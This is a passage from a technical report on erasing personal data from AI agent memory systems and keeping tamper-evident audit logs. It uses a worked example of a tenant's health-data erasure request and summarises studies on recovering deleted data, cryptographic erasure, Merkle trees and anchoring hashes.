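Several faults that Mem0 has corrected show why it is not enough to record an overall "success" for a deletion. Before version 2.0.15, the function for deleting all of a user's memories fetched only one page of results, often about 100, and silently left the rest. Before version 2.0.7, one form of that function stopped at the first error, after deleting only some of the memories. Before version 2.0.13, a full reset could leave old embeddings on disk if the software couldn't remove their folder. A count of the items found and removed in each store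 would have exposed all three faults.

The list of stores has to extend beyond the memory layer. Mem0 warns customers that conversation logs, analytics, uploaded files, backups and training pipelines need their own erasure controls. The list should also include copies of the deleted memory's content in other memories the agent derived from it. For items that are kept, the record can only include the reason, and whether that reason is valid under the GDPR is a legal question.

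Without the block on re-ingestion, a deleted fact may return. Mem0's extraction model also receives recent messages, so if the original message is still among them, the model could extract the fact again on its next run. The block should identify the message by its id, because a copy of the text would preserve what was meant to be deleted. It should not apply if Mara mentions her concentrator again herself.

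### Deleted text in Mem0's history table

The history table that Ameur and colleagues found in Mem0 2.2.1 is unencrypted. If the association used this version, deleting mem-41 would leave a readable copy of "Mara uses an oxygen concentrator at home" in that table.

Mem0's changelog still listed 2.2.1 as the newest release in late November 2026, and no entry from 2.0.7 onwards mentions removing deleted text from the history. Yet Mem0 tells customers that deletion satisfies GDPR erasure requests in both its hosted service and its open-source software. To verify a deletion, it suggests reading the confirmation message and then repeating the search or checking the dashboard or logs. Repeating the search would not reveal deleted text left in the history table, because Mem0 searches the memories and not that table.

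Keeping the old text makes sense for some removals, because someone can then restore a note that the agent discarded by mistake. Keeping it is wrong when the removal is meant to erase the text, and a function that receives only a memory's id cannot determine which kind of removal it is performing.

Ameur and colleagues avoided the problem in their own system by keeping the history only in RAM. This leaves no copy on disk, but the history disappears whenever the program restarts, and an auditor loses the dates and ids as well as the text. An operator who needs an audit trail could keep the row and blank the text, as Anthropic's redaction does.

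### The deletion record for Mara's request

On 15 July Mara asks the association to erase her health data. She gives no ids, so the association has to work out which records the request covers. Her message of 3 March has one sentence about her health and one about her working hours, so the association removes only the sentence about her health. It also rewrites the profile summary, mem-43, without the health information.

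The "erasure requested" record contains the request's id, er-6, and the time, 09:12. It adds that Mara was signed in to the tenant portal and asked for all her health data. On the evening of 15 July, the deletion record reads:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Request | er-6, 15 July, 09:12; erasure requested by the person |
| Requester | Mara, signed in to the tenant portal |
| Scope found | msg-301, characters 1–66; mem-41; mem-43; the embeddings of all three; her complaint of 1 July, c-19; the raw output in log record ext-88. Method: lineage links and a text search |
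| Stores touched | Message database; memory store; history table; vector index; complaints file; audit log; nightly backups |
| Result per store | Message database: passage removed, 11:40. Memory store: mem-41 deleted, mem-43 rewritten, 11:41. History table: old text blanked in two rows, 11:42. Vector index: three embeddings removed, two recomputed from the remaining text, 11:44. Complaints file and audit log: no change. Backups: pending |
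| Items kept and why | c-19 and ext-88: evidence in the open complaint about decision d-518; review on 1 September |
| Completion time | Pending; the last backup with the old text expires on 14 August |
| Block on re-ingestion | Original version of msg-301: barred from extraction and from any restored backup |

The record contains no mention of an illness or device, but anyone who reads it learns that the association held health data about Mara. Mem-42, the fact about her night work, doesn't appear because her request doesn't cover it.

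The association should keep the block outside the backups. If it restores the backup of 14 July after a disk failure, mem-41 and the original message will return, and the restored files will contain no record of her request. Staff then have to apply the block before the agent starts running again, and log that they did so.

On 14 August, when the last of those backups expires, the association adds a second record with the result for the backups and the completion time. It leaves the July record unchanged, so an auditor can see that the association reported the erasure as unfinished for thirty days. The second record also has to list the two kept items again, because they are still in the complaints file and the audit log.

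## Whether a deletion reached the copies

Mara's deletion record of 15 July lists every item the association found, but an auditor can't tell from the list whether the search missed any. The association could delete her message and log the deletion accurately while the fact about her oxygen concentrator survived in a summary, an embedding, an index file or a backup.

The items to look for are those in the message's lineage closure, which consists of the message and everything the agent derived from it, directly or through other memories. The closure of Mara's March message includes the two extracted facts, the profile summary that the model wrote from them, and all the embeddings. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) similarly defines deletion in conversations with a language model as removing the content that matches the request and every later message derived from it. This is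 possible only if the software has recorded where each message came from.

### Recovering a secret after deleting its source

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how much information survives when an agent deletes only the original message. They invented 200 user profiles, each with a secret code. For each profile, one agent received the secret in a message, built a summary of its records and then deleted the message. A matched agent went through the same steps with a neutral message. Guessing would help both agents equally, so any difference between them must come from receiving the secret.

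With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, one direct question recovered the deleted secret for 68 per cent of the first 200 profiles and 64 per cent of a second 200, which had unfamiliar kinds of secret and wording. Agents that had never seen the secret did not produce it for any profile in either set.

The averages combine very different results. In the first set, recovery was between 76 and 100 per cent when at least one message stated the whole secret, and zero when separate messages each held a part. But a further experiment showed that splitting a secret gives little protection. The researchers stored the three parts of a code in separate records, along with the rule for combining them. Qwen and two other small models, Mistral and Phi-3, then reconstructed 62 to 99 per cent of the codes, although memory contained no complete code that a text search could have found for deletion.

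Recovery fell to zero when the software removed or rebuilt every summary whose recorded lineage included the deleted message. That result depends on complete lineage, which the test software had because it built each summary itself, by joining messages word for word, and recorded every source. If one link had been missing, the software would not have removed or rebuilt the summary concerned, and the secret would have stayed there. Saleh and colleagues therefore call the result an idealised upper bound. Word-for-word copying also makes leaks more likely than in a real memory layer, where a summary may drop the secret.

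In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), summaries leaked about as much when the software deleted only the raw record as when it deleted nothing. Rewriting the summary from cleaned input, removing it, and replacing it with a tombstone each reduced recovery to zero, so an operator can choose among them based on what else the summary contains. Mara's summary also covers her night work, which is a reason to rewrite it.

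### Embeddings in index files and backups

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, loaded 5,000 Wikipedia extracts into ChromaDB, a database for embeddings, and deleted 500 of them. ChromaDB's normal interface then returned nothing for the deleted ids. But the database had only marked the embeddings as deleted, which keeps searches fast, and the researchers read all 500 from the index file.

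Vec2Text, a model that reconstructs text from an embedding, recovered 25.5 per cent of the personal names and 46.4 per cent of the places from deleted embeddings of 98 biographies of living people. It worked equally well on an index file from a backup. The rates depend heavily on the kind of text, since it reconstructed almost nothing from real intensive-care notes.

An attacker who already suspects what a deleted text said can check without reconstructing it, by computing embeddings for a few likely sentences and seeing which is closest to the deleted embedding. Ameur and colleagues tried this on 35 deleted secrets, mixing each true sentence with 99 false versions, and identified the true sentence for 26 of them.

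The entry "three embeddings removed" in Mara's deletion record is therefore ambiguous. The association should log whether it rebuilt the index file or only marked the embeddings as deleted.

### Which memories count as derived

Computing a closure requires a rule for deciding which records are a memory's parents. Ameur and colleagues test two rules. Their attributed rule picks the three items in the prompt whose embeddings are closest to the new memory's. Their sound rule counts everything in the prompt as a parent, including recent messages and every retrieved memory.

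They prove that, under the sound rule, nothing outside a message's closure can depend on what the message said. The proof takes the memories in the order in which the agent wrote them:

1. Assume that the user's messages and other sources are independent of one another, so no other source depends on the forgotten message.
2. Take the earliest derived memory outside the closure. None of its parents is in the closure, because otherwise it would be in the closure too.
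3. The model therefore wrote it from a prompt that did not depend on the forgotten message, so the memory doesn't depend on that message either.
4. The same argument then applies to the next memory, and so on to the last.

Even after the system deletes a fact, the information may remain in the model's weights, in copies someone took out of the system before the deletion request, or in another source.

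The last gap can be large. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, wrote 456 secrets into long conversations, together with ordinary messages that imply each secret without stating it. For example, a contract names a firm, a filing names its owner, and a dinner record names the owner's spouse. The researchers deleted the messages that stated a secret and everything derived from them. They then put a multiple-choice question to the model in two ways:

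- When the model relied on the assistant's own memory search, its success rate was 12 to 50 percentage points lower than before the deletion.
- When the researchers gave it the surviving evidence directly, it still answered 85 to 99 per cent of the questions correctly.

An assistant's failure to answer may therefore mean only that its search missed the evidence. Zhang and colleagues' figures show that an operator can erase a complete closure and still leave the fact easy to infer. They don't show how often secrets can be inferred from real conversations, because the researchers planted about eight clues per secret. Suppose Mara had also asked for warning of any power cut and mentioned that a respiratory nurse visits on Tuesdays. No lineage link would lead from her March message to those two statements, so the association would have to look for them separately.

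The sound rule also has the opposite fault of including memories that took nothing from the forgotten message. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a deletion procedure that removes items supported only by forgotten data and keeps those that other memories also support. This saves useful material, but it would be unsafe for Mara's profile summary. The memory of her night work would still support the summary, so the procedure could keep it, including its mention of the concentrator.

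### Erasing a closure with one key

Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying the key. It also works on copies that nobody can find or rewrite, such as those in old backups. But if each memory has its own independent key, destroying the key to Mara's message leaves the summary readable.

Linera, the system Ameur and colleagues built, makes each derived memory's key depend on the keys of its parents:

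key(source) = F(*S*, tag)

key(derived memory) = H(key(parent 1), …, key(parent *m*), F(*S*, tag))

Here *S* is a master key, and the tag is a random public number that identifies the record. F computes a secret value from *S* and the tag, and H mixes its inputs into a new key that can't be computed if any input is missing. Once the key to Mara's message is gone, the keys to both facts and, through them, the key to the profile summary are gone too, without the software having to find any of them.

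The master key must stop producing one source's key but still produce all the others. Linera does this with a tree of secret numbers. The software can compute each pair of numbers from the number above them, but nobody can compute upwards. The numbers at the bottom are the values of F.

Suppose there are eight tags, from 0 to 7, and the software has to forget tag 5. It discards the number at the top of the tree and keeps three from lower down. One leads to tags 0 to 3, one leads to tags 6 and 7, and one is the value for tag 4. The software can still compute the other seven values but can never compute the value for tag 5 again. Real tags have 32 bits, so forgetting one record adds at most 32 numbers to the master key.

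Linera encrypts embeddings in groups, and each group's key depends on the keys of all its members. Forgetting one member makes every old copy of the group unreadable. Just before forgetting a member, the software decrypts the group, then rebuilds it without the forgotten items.

To compare Linera with other methods, the researchers planted 71 secrets in the ten LoCoMo conversations and had a seven-billion-parameter model write the memories. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and assumed that an attacker had obtained every file and all current keys.

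| Deletion method | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Logical deletion | 70 |
| One key per object | 67 |
| One key per group of sessions | 67 |
| Linera with the attributed rule | 13 |
| Linera with the sound rule | 0 |

A secret counted as recovered if the attacker learned either its exact text or just its topic, such as "door code". With one key per object, all the leaks came from the model's own copies, and 60 of the 67 secrets were readable word for word in a derived memory. With the attributed rule, only topics leaked. The comparison is slightly unfair to the methods above Linera in the table, because they erased only the original messages. An operator who used one key per object could look up the closure and destroy every key in it, but would need complete lineage and have to process every item.

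Linera's guarantee fails if the attacker has an old master key. If the association's nightly backup included the master key, anyone with the backup of 14 July could decrypt everything Mara erased on 15 July. A deleted key can also remain on the disk. Chakraborttii and colleagues warn that SQLite, a common database, marks a deleted row for later overwriting but doesn't clear it, and they recommend keeping keys in dedicated hardware.

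Linera leaves the lineage links readable, so an attacker could see that a forgotten message had existed and how many memories came from it. The guarantee also covers only what Linera tracked, so a tool that reads memories without going through Linera could create untracked copies.

### What complete erasure costs

The sound rule erases every memory whose prompt contained forgotten material, even indirectly. Suppose a memory goes back to *f* conversational turns, and users ask the agent to forget a random share *p* of all turns. The memory survives only if none of its own turns is among them:

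chance of survival = (1 − *p*)^*f*

Suppose users delete 1 per cent of turns, and deleting a turn also deletes every memory written from it. The agent then loses about 4 per cent of memories written from 4 turns (1 − 0.99⁴) and about 63 per cent of those written from 100 turns (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Ameur and colleagues measured losses close to these predictions. In one setting, the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, so each memory drew on an average of 181.5 turns. Forgetting 1 per cent of turns erased 73.0 per cent of the memories, while the formula, applied to the actual spread of turns per memory, predicts 77.2 per cent. In the other setting, the model extracted facts from four turns at a time and saw no earlier memories. Forgetting 1 per cent of turns then erased 3.8 per cent of the memories, as predicted.

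The agent can rewrite lost memories from the remaining turns. With whole-session summaries, forgetting 1 per cent of turns cut the question-answering score from 27.8 to 13.8. Re-summarising 169 sessions took 19 minutes and restored the score to 27.9. When memories were extracted from four turns at a time, the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7.

Short extraction windows therefore seem better for an agent that has to honour erasure requests, at least with models of this size. But they are riskier if the operator ignores lineage, because the model copied 68 of the 71 secrets word for word from short windows, compared with 60 from whole sessions.

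Mem0's default settings work poorly with the sound rule because its extraction model is given the last ten messages and related memories. When the researchers added Linera to Mem0 2.2.1 and processed 60 messages, forgetting the messages that contained secrets left only 3 of 130 memories readable. An association that applied the sound rule to Mem0 would probably have to rebuild nearly all its memories about a tenant.

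### Commercial assistants after a full deletion

Users of commercial assistants can't inspect the lineage or the files, so they can check a deletion only by asking. They may also have to delete the same information in several places. According to Ding and colleagues, ChatGPT handles deletion separately for saved memories, chat history, files and connected apps.

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited five assistants in June and July 2026. They invented two people with about 83 personal details each, from passport numbers to medical conditions, and disclosed the details in ordinary chats. In other chats they pasted text containing phrases such as "remember this". They then deleted all chats and saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked about each detail, either directly or indirectly, such as through tasks that required the detail. The table gives the share of replies that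 revealed the right answer.

| Assistant | Ordinary chats, direct questions | Ordinary chats, indirect | Pasted text, direct questions | Pasted text, indirect | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 6.4% | 28.3% | 9.9% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 12.1% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 2.9% | 7.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

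The audit did not include accounts that had never received the details, so some of these answers may be guesses. An assistant could easily guess someone's relationship status but is unlikely to guess ulcerative colitis, which ChatGPT still revealed. The percentages are uncertain, but the evidence that some details survived is fairly strong.

Copilot's results support that reading. Before the researchers deleted its saved memories, direct questions revealed 24.8 per cent after ordinary chats and 33.3 per cent after pasted text. Deletion cut the second figure to 1.9 per cent but hardly changed the first. Guessing should have worked about equally well in both cases, so the deletion may have failed in one of them, or Microsoft may have changed the service during the study.

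Before the full deletion, direct questions showed that the assistants had stored more of the 83 details than their memory pages displayed, by an average of 21 percentage points. A user therefore can't conclude from an empty page that the assistant has forgotten everything. The audit used only two invented people and free accounts, so it can't establish how often deletion fails for users in general.

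### Deletion from a model's internal memory

A conversation can also persist as numbers inside a running model. As the model reads, it computes two lists of numbers for each token, called a key (unrelated to encryption keys) and a value, and uses them when it processes later text. If a service stores these numbers as memory, deleting the transcript does not delete them.

In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) modified Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to record which stored numbers belong to which exchange. When a user asks to delete an exchange, the software excludes that exchange's numbers and recalculates a filter over the rest. But the model computed some of the remaining numbers while the exchange was still in its context, so they may carry traces of it. Ramesh therefore compared the edited memory with one rebuilt from a conversation that never contained the exchange.

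| Condition | Questions where any of 200 answers revealed the secret, out of 18 | Long conversations where the answer revealed it, out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange still stored, model told to forget it | 18 | 54 |
| Exchange deleted from the stored numbers | 3 | 15 |
| Exchange never stored | 3 | 13 |

Telling the model to forget hardly worked. In the 18-question test, the model revealed the same three answers with the edited memory as with the memory that had never stored them, so it could probably guess those. One of the long conversations gives an example of a good deletion. The user first mentioned a mortgage approval of $350,000 and later updated it to $400,000. After Ramesh deleted the update, the model answered $350,000, as it did with a memory rebuilt without the update.

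An attacker who could read the model's answer probabilities could partly tell the edited memory from one that had never stored the exchange. Across 16 records, the median score on this test was 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and every record scored above 0.5. In a pilot with long conversations, the deletion made the secret less probable than if the model had never seen it, so an unusually low probability could be a sign that something had been deleted.

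Editing the numbers took about as long as rebuilding the modified model's memory, and 36 times as long as rebuilding the original Gemma's. Until editing becomes faster, rebuilding the memory from the cleaned transcript is simpler and more thorough. The study used a small model, and its 96 conversations were three versions each of 32 cases.

### How to test a deletion by asking

A deletion test questions the agent after a deletion to see whether it can still reveal the information. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such tests to check whether agents forget information when users ask them to in conversation. They put 135 requests, such as one to forget an address, into invented dialogues and tested six memory systems with up to three language models. No system passed the tests for more than 1.5 per cent of the requests.

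To pass, a system had to stop revealing the information, even when asked five kinds of trick question, and still remember unrelated facts and learn new ones. Many systems failed because they had no way to act on the request to forget. The simplest one stored "please forget my address" as another message. In an audit log, this failure would appear as an "erasure requested" record with no deletion after it. If the software didn't recognise the request, the log would lack that record too.

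These experiments suggest six precautions for an operator's own tests:

- **Ask before the deletion too.** Xie and colleagues gave credit for forgetting only if the system revealed the fact in a matching dialogue without the request. Otherwise, a system that never stored the fact would seem to forget it perfectly.
- **Estimate how often the model guesses.** A store that never held the fact shows how often the model gets it right by chance.
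- **Give the model the surviving records directly.** As *MemCut* shows, the agent's own search may miss evidence that another search would find.
- **Read the full replies.** In one of the tests by Saleh and colleagues, the scoring software reported no leaks for Mistral, although 77 of its 104 replies contained the secret in a format the software didn't recognise.
- **Ask about facts that should remain.** With one model, the memory system LangMem preserved only 20 per cent of the unrelated facts.
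- **Turn off memory writing during the test.** Otherwise, the agent may save a secret that the test has just recovered. When Saleh and colleagues let Qwen do this, it revealed the secret in a later session in all 76 cases, up from 64.

A test question can disclose the fact that should have been erased. If the log contained "Does Mara use an oxygen concentrator?", any reader could guess why someone had asked. The association should instead use a standard set of general questions for every erasure of health data, and log only the set's version number and the results.

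### Event types for copies and deletion tests

| Event type | Fields | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage recorded | Id and version of the derived item; ids and versions of all its parents; rule for choosing parents; any input the software could not identify | What could have influenced this item? |
| Closure computed | Request id; starting records; rule; every item found; items left unchanged, with the reason and the reviewer; missing links | Which copies did the deletion have to reach? |
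| Derived item rebuilt | Ids of the old and new versions; everything shown to the model; model and prompt version; what happened to the old text | Did the model write the replacement without seeing the erased material? |
| Deletion tested by query | Request id; version of the question set; whether the model used the agent's search or received the records directly; number of replies; results before and after; who read the replies | Can the agent still reveal the information? |

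A "fact proposed" record lists the extraction model's inputs. The "lineage recorded" event turns that list into links that software can follow, and also covers items that no extraction call produces, such as embeddings. If a tool added text to the prompt that the memory layer could not trace, the field for unidentified inputs lets an auditor see that the closure may be incomplete.

For Mara's profile summary, mem-43, the log would contain:

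| Time | Event type | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 14:02:20 | Lineage recorded | mem-43, version 1; parents: mem-41 and mem-42; rule: everything in the prompt; no unidentified inputs |
| 15 July, 11:35 | Closure computed | Request er-6; start: msg-301, characters 1–66; same rule; found mem-41, mem-42, mem-43 and their embeddings; mem-42 left unchanged because it contains no health information, checked by the data protection officer; no missing links |
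| 15 July, 11:41 | Derived item rebuilt | mem-43, version 1 replaced by version 2; shown: the remaining text of msg-301; summary model 4.1, prompt version 3; old text blanked |
| 17 July, 11:45 | Deletion tested by query | Request er-6; health question set, version 3; 60 replies using the agent's search and 60 with all surviving memories in the prompt; health information revealed before deletion: yes; after: no; night work still known; memory writing off; replies read by the data protection officer, then deleted |

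The third record shows that the model wrote the new summary from "I also work nights" alone. The association could instead have given the model the old summary and told it to leave out anything about health. The result might have read the same, but it would have been derived from the erased text, so someone would have had to check it for leftover hints, such as "needs reliable power".

Mem-42, "Mara works nights", is a harder case. The model saw the sentence about the concentrator when it wrote this fact, so the sound rule puts it in the closure, and Linera would have made it unreadable. The association read the fact and kept it, which is reasonable for three words that clearly contain nothing about her health. Reading a long summary would be weaker evidence that it contained no health information, so a rewrite would be safer.

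The closure doesn't contain Mara's complaint of 1 July, c-19, because she repeated the fact there herself, which makes the complaint a separate source. The association found it only through its text search, which also found the copy in log record ext-88. The test of 17 July could not have detected either item, because the agent cannot access the complaints file or the audit log. The test also could not have detected the old text in the backups, so the association should repeat it if it ever restores a backup.

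## Showing that the log has not been altered

The ranking record of 10 June shows why the repair agent overlooked Mara's oxygen concentrator, but only if nobody at the housing association has changed the record since.

### Four properties of a trustworthy log

People who call a log "trustworthy" may have any of four properties in mind, and a log can have one without the others.

| Property | Question in Mara's case | What can supply it |
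|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Is this the ranking record that the software wrote on 10 June? | Hashes, if someone outside the association holds one of them |
| Complete | Did the agent run a search that isn't in the log? | A second log by a different writer, or a list of expected events |
| True when written | Did the search really return those two memories? | Comparison with an independent record, or recomputing the result |
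| Readable by an outsider | Can an expert acting for Mara open the log and check it? | Access, documented fields and free checking tools |

Cryptography supplies the first property and helps with the fourth, because it lets an outsider check one record without seeing the others. It can't show that a log is complete or true, because a writer can leave records out or hash or sign false ones. Nian and colleagues grade logs as 0 (no protection), 1 (append-only), 2 (hash-chained) or 3 (signed). These grades measure only protection against alteration, so even a grade 3 log can be false or have gaps. Only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

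### Hashes and the hash chain

A hash function turns any data into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits. The same data always give the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. If Mara had the hash of a record, she could tell whether the association later showed her the same record.

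Separate hashes would reveal an edited record but not a missing one. A hash chain therefore includes the previous hash in each new one:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

The first record has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros.

Suppose the log has three records. On 2 July someone at the association removes the concentrator memory (mem-41) from the candidates in the second record so that the ranking formula no longer seems to be at fault. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

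| Record | Hash stored in June | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Formula version 3 takes effect | 7a1c | 7a1c |
| 2. Search s-212: candidates mem-57, mem-55 (mem-41 removed) | c05e | 3d92 |
| 3. Decision d-518: ordinary queue | 18f4 | b6a7 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch at record 2. Record 3 doesn't match either, although nobody changed it, because its hash depends on record 2's hash. If the editor replaces c05e with 3d92, record 2 passes and the mismatch moves to record 3. To hide the edit, the editor has to recompute every hash from record 2 to the end.

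### Merkle trees

To check one record against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor needs every later record too, and in the association's log most of those concern other tenants. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value, the root, is left. For four records with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

root = H(H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*))

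To prove that the third record belongs to the tree, the association shows the auditor that record and two hashes, *d* and H(*a*, *b*). The auditor computes *c* from the record, combines it with *d*, combines the result with H(*a*, *b*), and checks that the final hash matches the root.

Each extra level doubles the number of records and adds one hash to the proof. A proof needs two hashes for four records, three for eight, and 20 for 2²⁰, or about a million. If each hash is 32 bytes, the 20-hash proof is 640 bytes.

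Hash chains and Merkle trees are well established. Seyedkazemi Ardebili traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites, uses Merkle trees.

### Why someone else has to hold a hash

The editor in the example could recompute the later hashes in seconds, and the altered chain would pass every check. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents that design genomes, reports that whoever controls both the system's log and its verifier can rewrite the chain from any point. They can also cut off the newest records, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A signature doesn't prevent either change if the organisation that controls the log also holds the signing key.

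The remedy, called anchoring, is to deposit the latest hash with someone else. A deposit protects only the records that existed when it was made. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, tested this with a log of 600 entries and a hash deposited after entry 400. Cutting the log to 350 entries was detectable, but cutting it to 550 was not. If the association made its first deposit on 2 July, it would only record the log's state that day, including any earlier edits.

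| Place of deposit | How it works | Whom Mara has to trust | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked storage | The association saves the hash where nobody can change it for a set period | The association or its storage provider | The association controls what goes in and who can look |
| Timestamp authority | An outside body signs the hash with the date and time | The authority | The association could get two versions stamped and show only one |
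| Public log | An outside operator adds the hash to a Merkle tree that anyone can inspect | The log's operator | Both sides have to accept that log |
| Blockchain | Many independent computers keep the hash in a shared ledger | No single organisation, but the network must stay available | Fees, and nobody can withdraw a published hash |

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the point that when an operator runs its own append-only log, outsiders still have to trust the operator. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) consider locked storage sufficient for internal audits. They suggest a timestamp authority or public log if the parties have agreed on one in advance, and a blockchain if they haven't. Their own system uses a blockchain, which they did not test against the alternatives.

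For a housing association, an established timestamp authority is probably enough. The association could also give Mara a hash, since Zhou notes that a receipt kept by someone else can expose a shortened log. If the message confirming her repair on 10 June had included the latest hash, she could check that the log still produces the same value.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues assume that an attacker takes over the computer the agent runs on. The attacker may then edit, delete or reorder earlier records, or fork the log by keeping two versions and showing them to different people. The system doesn't protect records written after the takeover, because the attacker can write false ones.

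The recorder describes each action in eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
- the policy checks
- any human approval
- what actually ran
- its effects
- the sources the agent retrieved, with their hashes
- the versions of the code
- any other agent that delegated the task

The full content of each event is encrypted with its own key and stored separately, and the record in the chain contains only a hash of that content. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can therefore receive just three keys.

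After every 100 events, the recorder builds a Merkle tree and combines its root *M* with the value from the previous batch:

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁)

It sends *R*ₜ to the blockchain with a pointer to the previous value, so a missing batch leaves a visible break in the chain. The researchers tried each attack at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events.

| Attack | Detected with a hash chain | With Merkle trees added | With blockchain deposits added |
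|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last record, which no later record refers to. These results confirm that the code works as designed, but they do not show much about how it would handle a capable attacker. The simulated attacker did not change the later hashes, and an attacker who recomputed them would have passed the chain's check every time.

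Recording an event took 512 bytes and a median of 47.6 microseconds, compared with 272 bytes and 20.3 microseconds for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch, but that is short compared with a call to a language model.

At the fees the researchers assumed, depositing hashes for 100,000 events would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At one event per second, a batch of 100 events stays open for 100 seconds. A repair agent might take hours to log that many, so the association should close batches at fixed time intervals instead. One deposit an hour on the cheaper network would cost about $20 a year.

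The eight fields also make the log easier for an outsider to read. In a simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search of the policy field returned only that match.

### MemMark

An auditor may have only the memory store to work from, because the log has been lost or withheld. *MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) examines what an auditor can prove from the store alone when an attacker may have rewritten it, including any fields that name a memory's origin.

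A memory layer often has several equally good ways to store something. It can update one note or another, link a new fact to either of two old ones, or choose between "likes oat milk" and "prefers oat milk". MemMark has the model list four options with a weight for each, then uses a secret key to choose one. On average, it still picks each option as often as its weight implies. Someone with the key can later replay the choices and recover a 40-bit identifier hidden in them.

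For each choice, MemMark also stores a commitment, which is a hash of the context, the options, their weights, the option chosen and some values derived from the key. If this content is disclosed later, people can check it against the hash. Because the hash covers the options that were not chosen, nobody can later invent a different set of alternatives. At the end of each session, MemMark puts the commitments into a Merkle tree and signs the root together with the ids of the agent, user and session. Each memory has its own proof, so an auditor can check a surviving memory without needing the others.

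The researchers tested MemMark on ten LoCoMo conversations, with two memory systems and three models. They recovered all 40 bits from the final memory store alone. They recovered 15 per cent with the wrong key, and none with signed origin fields alone. When only half of an external log survived, they recovered about half of the bits.

They also tried nine kinds of tampering. The verifier reported mismatched commitments after edits and insertions. It reported missing entries after removals, while the remaining memories still passed. An auditor can therefore tell an altered memory from a removed one, but needs the deletion records to know whether a removal was legitimate.

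Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on answer quality, but not on time or storage. The average F1 score fell only from 0.2816 to 0.2804, but this combines a small gain on one memory system with a loss of about 5 per cent on the other. Listing four options instead of one presumably also makes every write slower and more expensive.

MemMark assumes that the attacker doesn't have the key. That suits a company whose memory store has been stolen, but in Mara's dispute the association would hold both the secret key and the signing key. It could build and sign a new history, so it would still have to deposit the signed roots elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a successful check doesn't show that a memory is true.

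### An event that nobody logged

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures, hash chains and deposited hashes can't reveal an action that the log's writer left out. Applied to Mara's case, the argument compares two possible histories:

1. In one, the agent ran only search s-212 on 10 June.
2. In the other, it also ran a search at 10:19 that returned the fact about her concentrator, and the memory layer didn't log it.
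3. The log is identical in both histories, and so are its hashes and any deposit.
4. Anyone who reads only this log must reach the same verdict in both cases. If they conclude that the log is complete, they are wrong in the second history. If they conclude that it isn't, they are wrong in the first.

An auditor can't tell from the log alone whether it is complete, but can compare it with a record that another team keeps. Zhao gives the example of an invented law firm whose agent sends emails. The agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments and passes every check, but the mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four from the same account. The auditor still can't be sure that the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the account.

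Records can also go missing by accident. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that approves or refuses agents' actions and logs each decision in a hash chain. In one setting, the database reported a record as saved before writing it to disk. Over five runs, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that the service had already sent out. Every chain still passed its check because the loss left it shorter but with its remaining links intact.

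With the safer setting, the service answers only after the record is saved to disk. Shaw tested this setting in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes, frozen databases and full disks. Across 155,946 requests, no decision was sent without a record. Saving the record took about 45 per cent of the server's time per decision, and one customer's chain could handle about 58 decisions per second, far more than a repair agent needs. Some logged decisions reached the requesting program late or never, so an auditor can't assume that a recorded decision was carried out.

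According to its source code (AlphaOne, 2026), the memory layer ai-memory has a hash-chained audit log that is off by default. When the log is on, a change to memory goes ahead even if its record can't be written, so the chain can miss changes. Records are numbered in sequence, so a lost record usually leaves a gap. But the numbering restarts with the program, so records lost just before a restart leave no gap.

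*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues that judging completeness requires an independent list of the events that should have happened. The association has such a list because its booking system numbers every repair. Each repair the agent booked should have a decision record and at least one retrieval record. Checking for these would reveal a missing decision record but not an extra search.

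### A false entry in a valid chain

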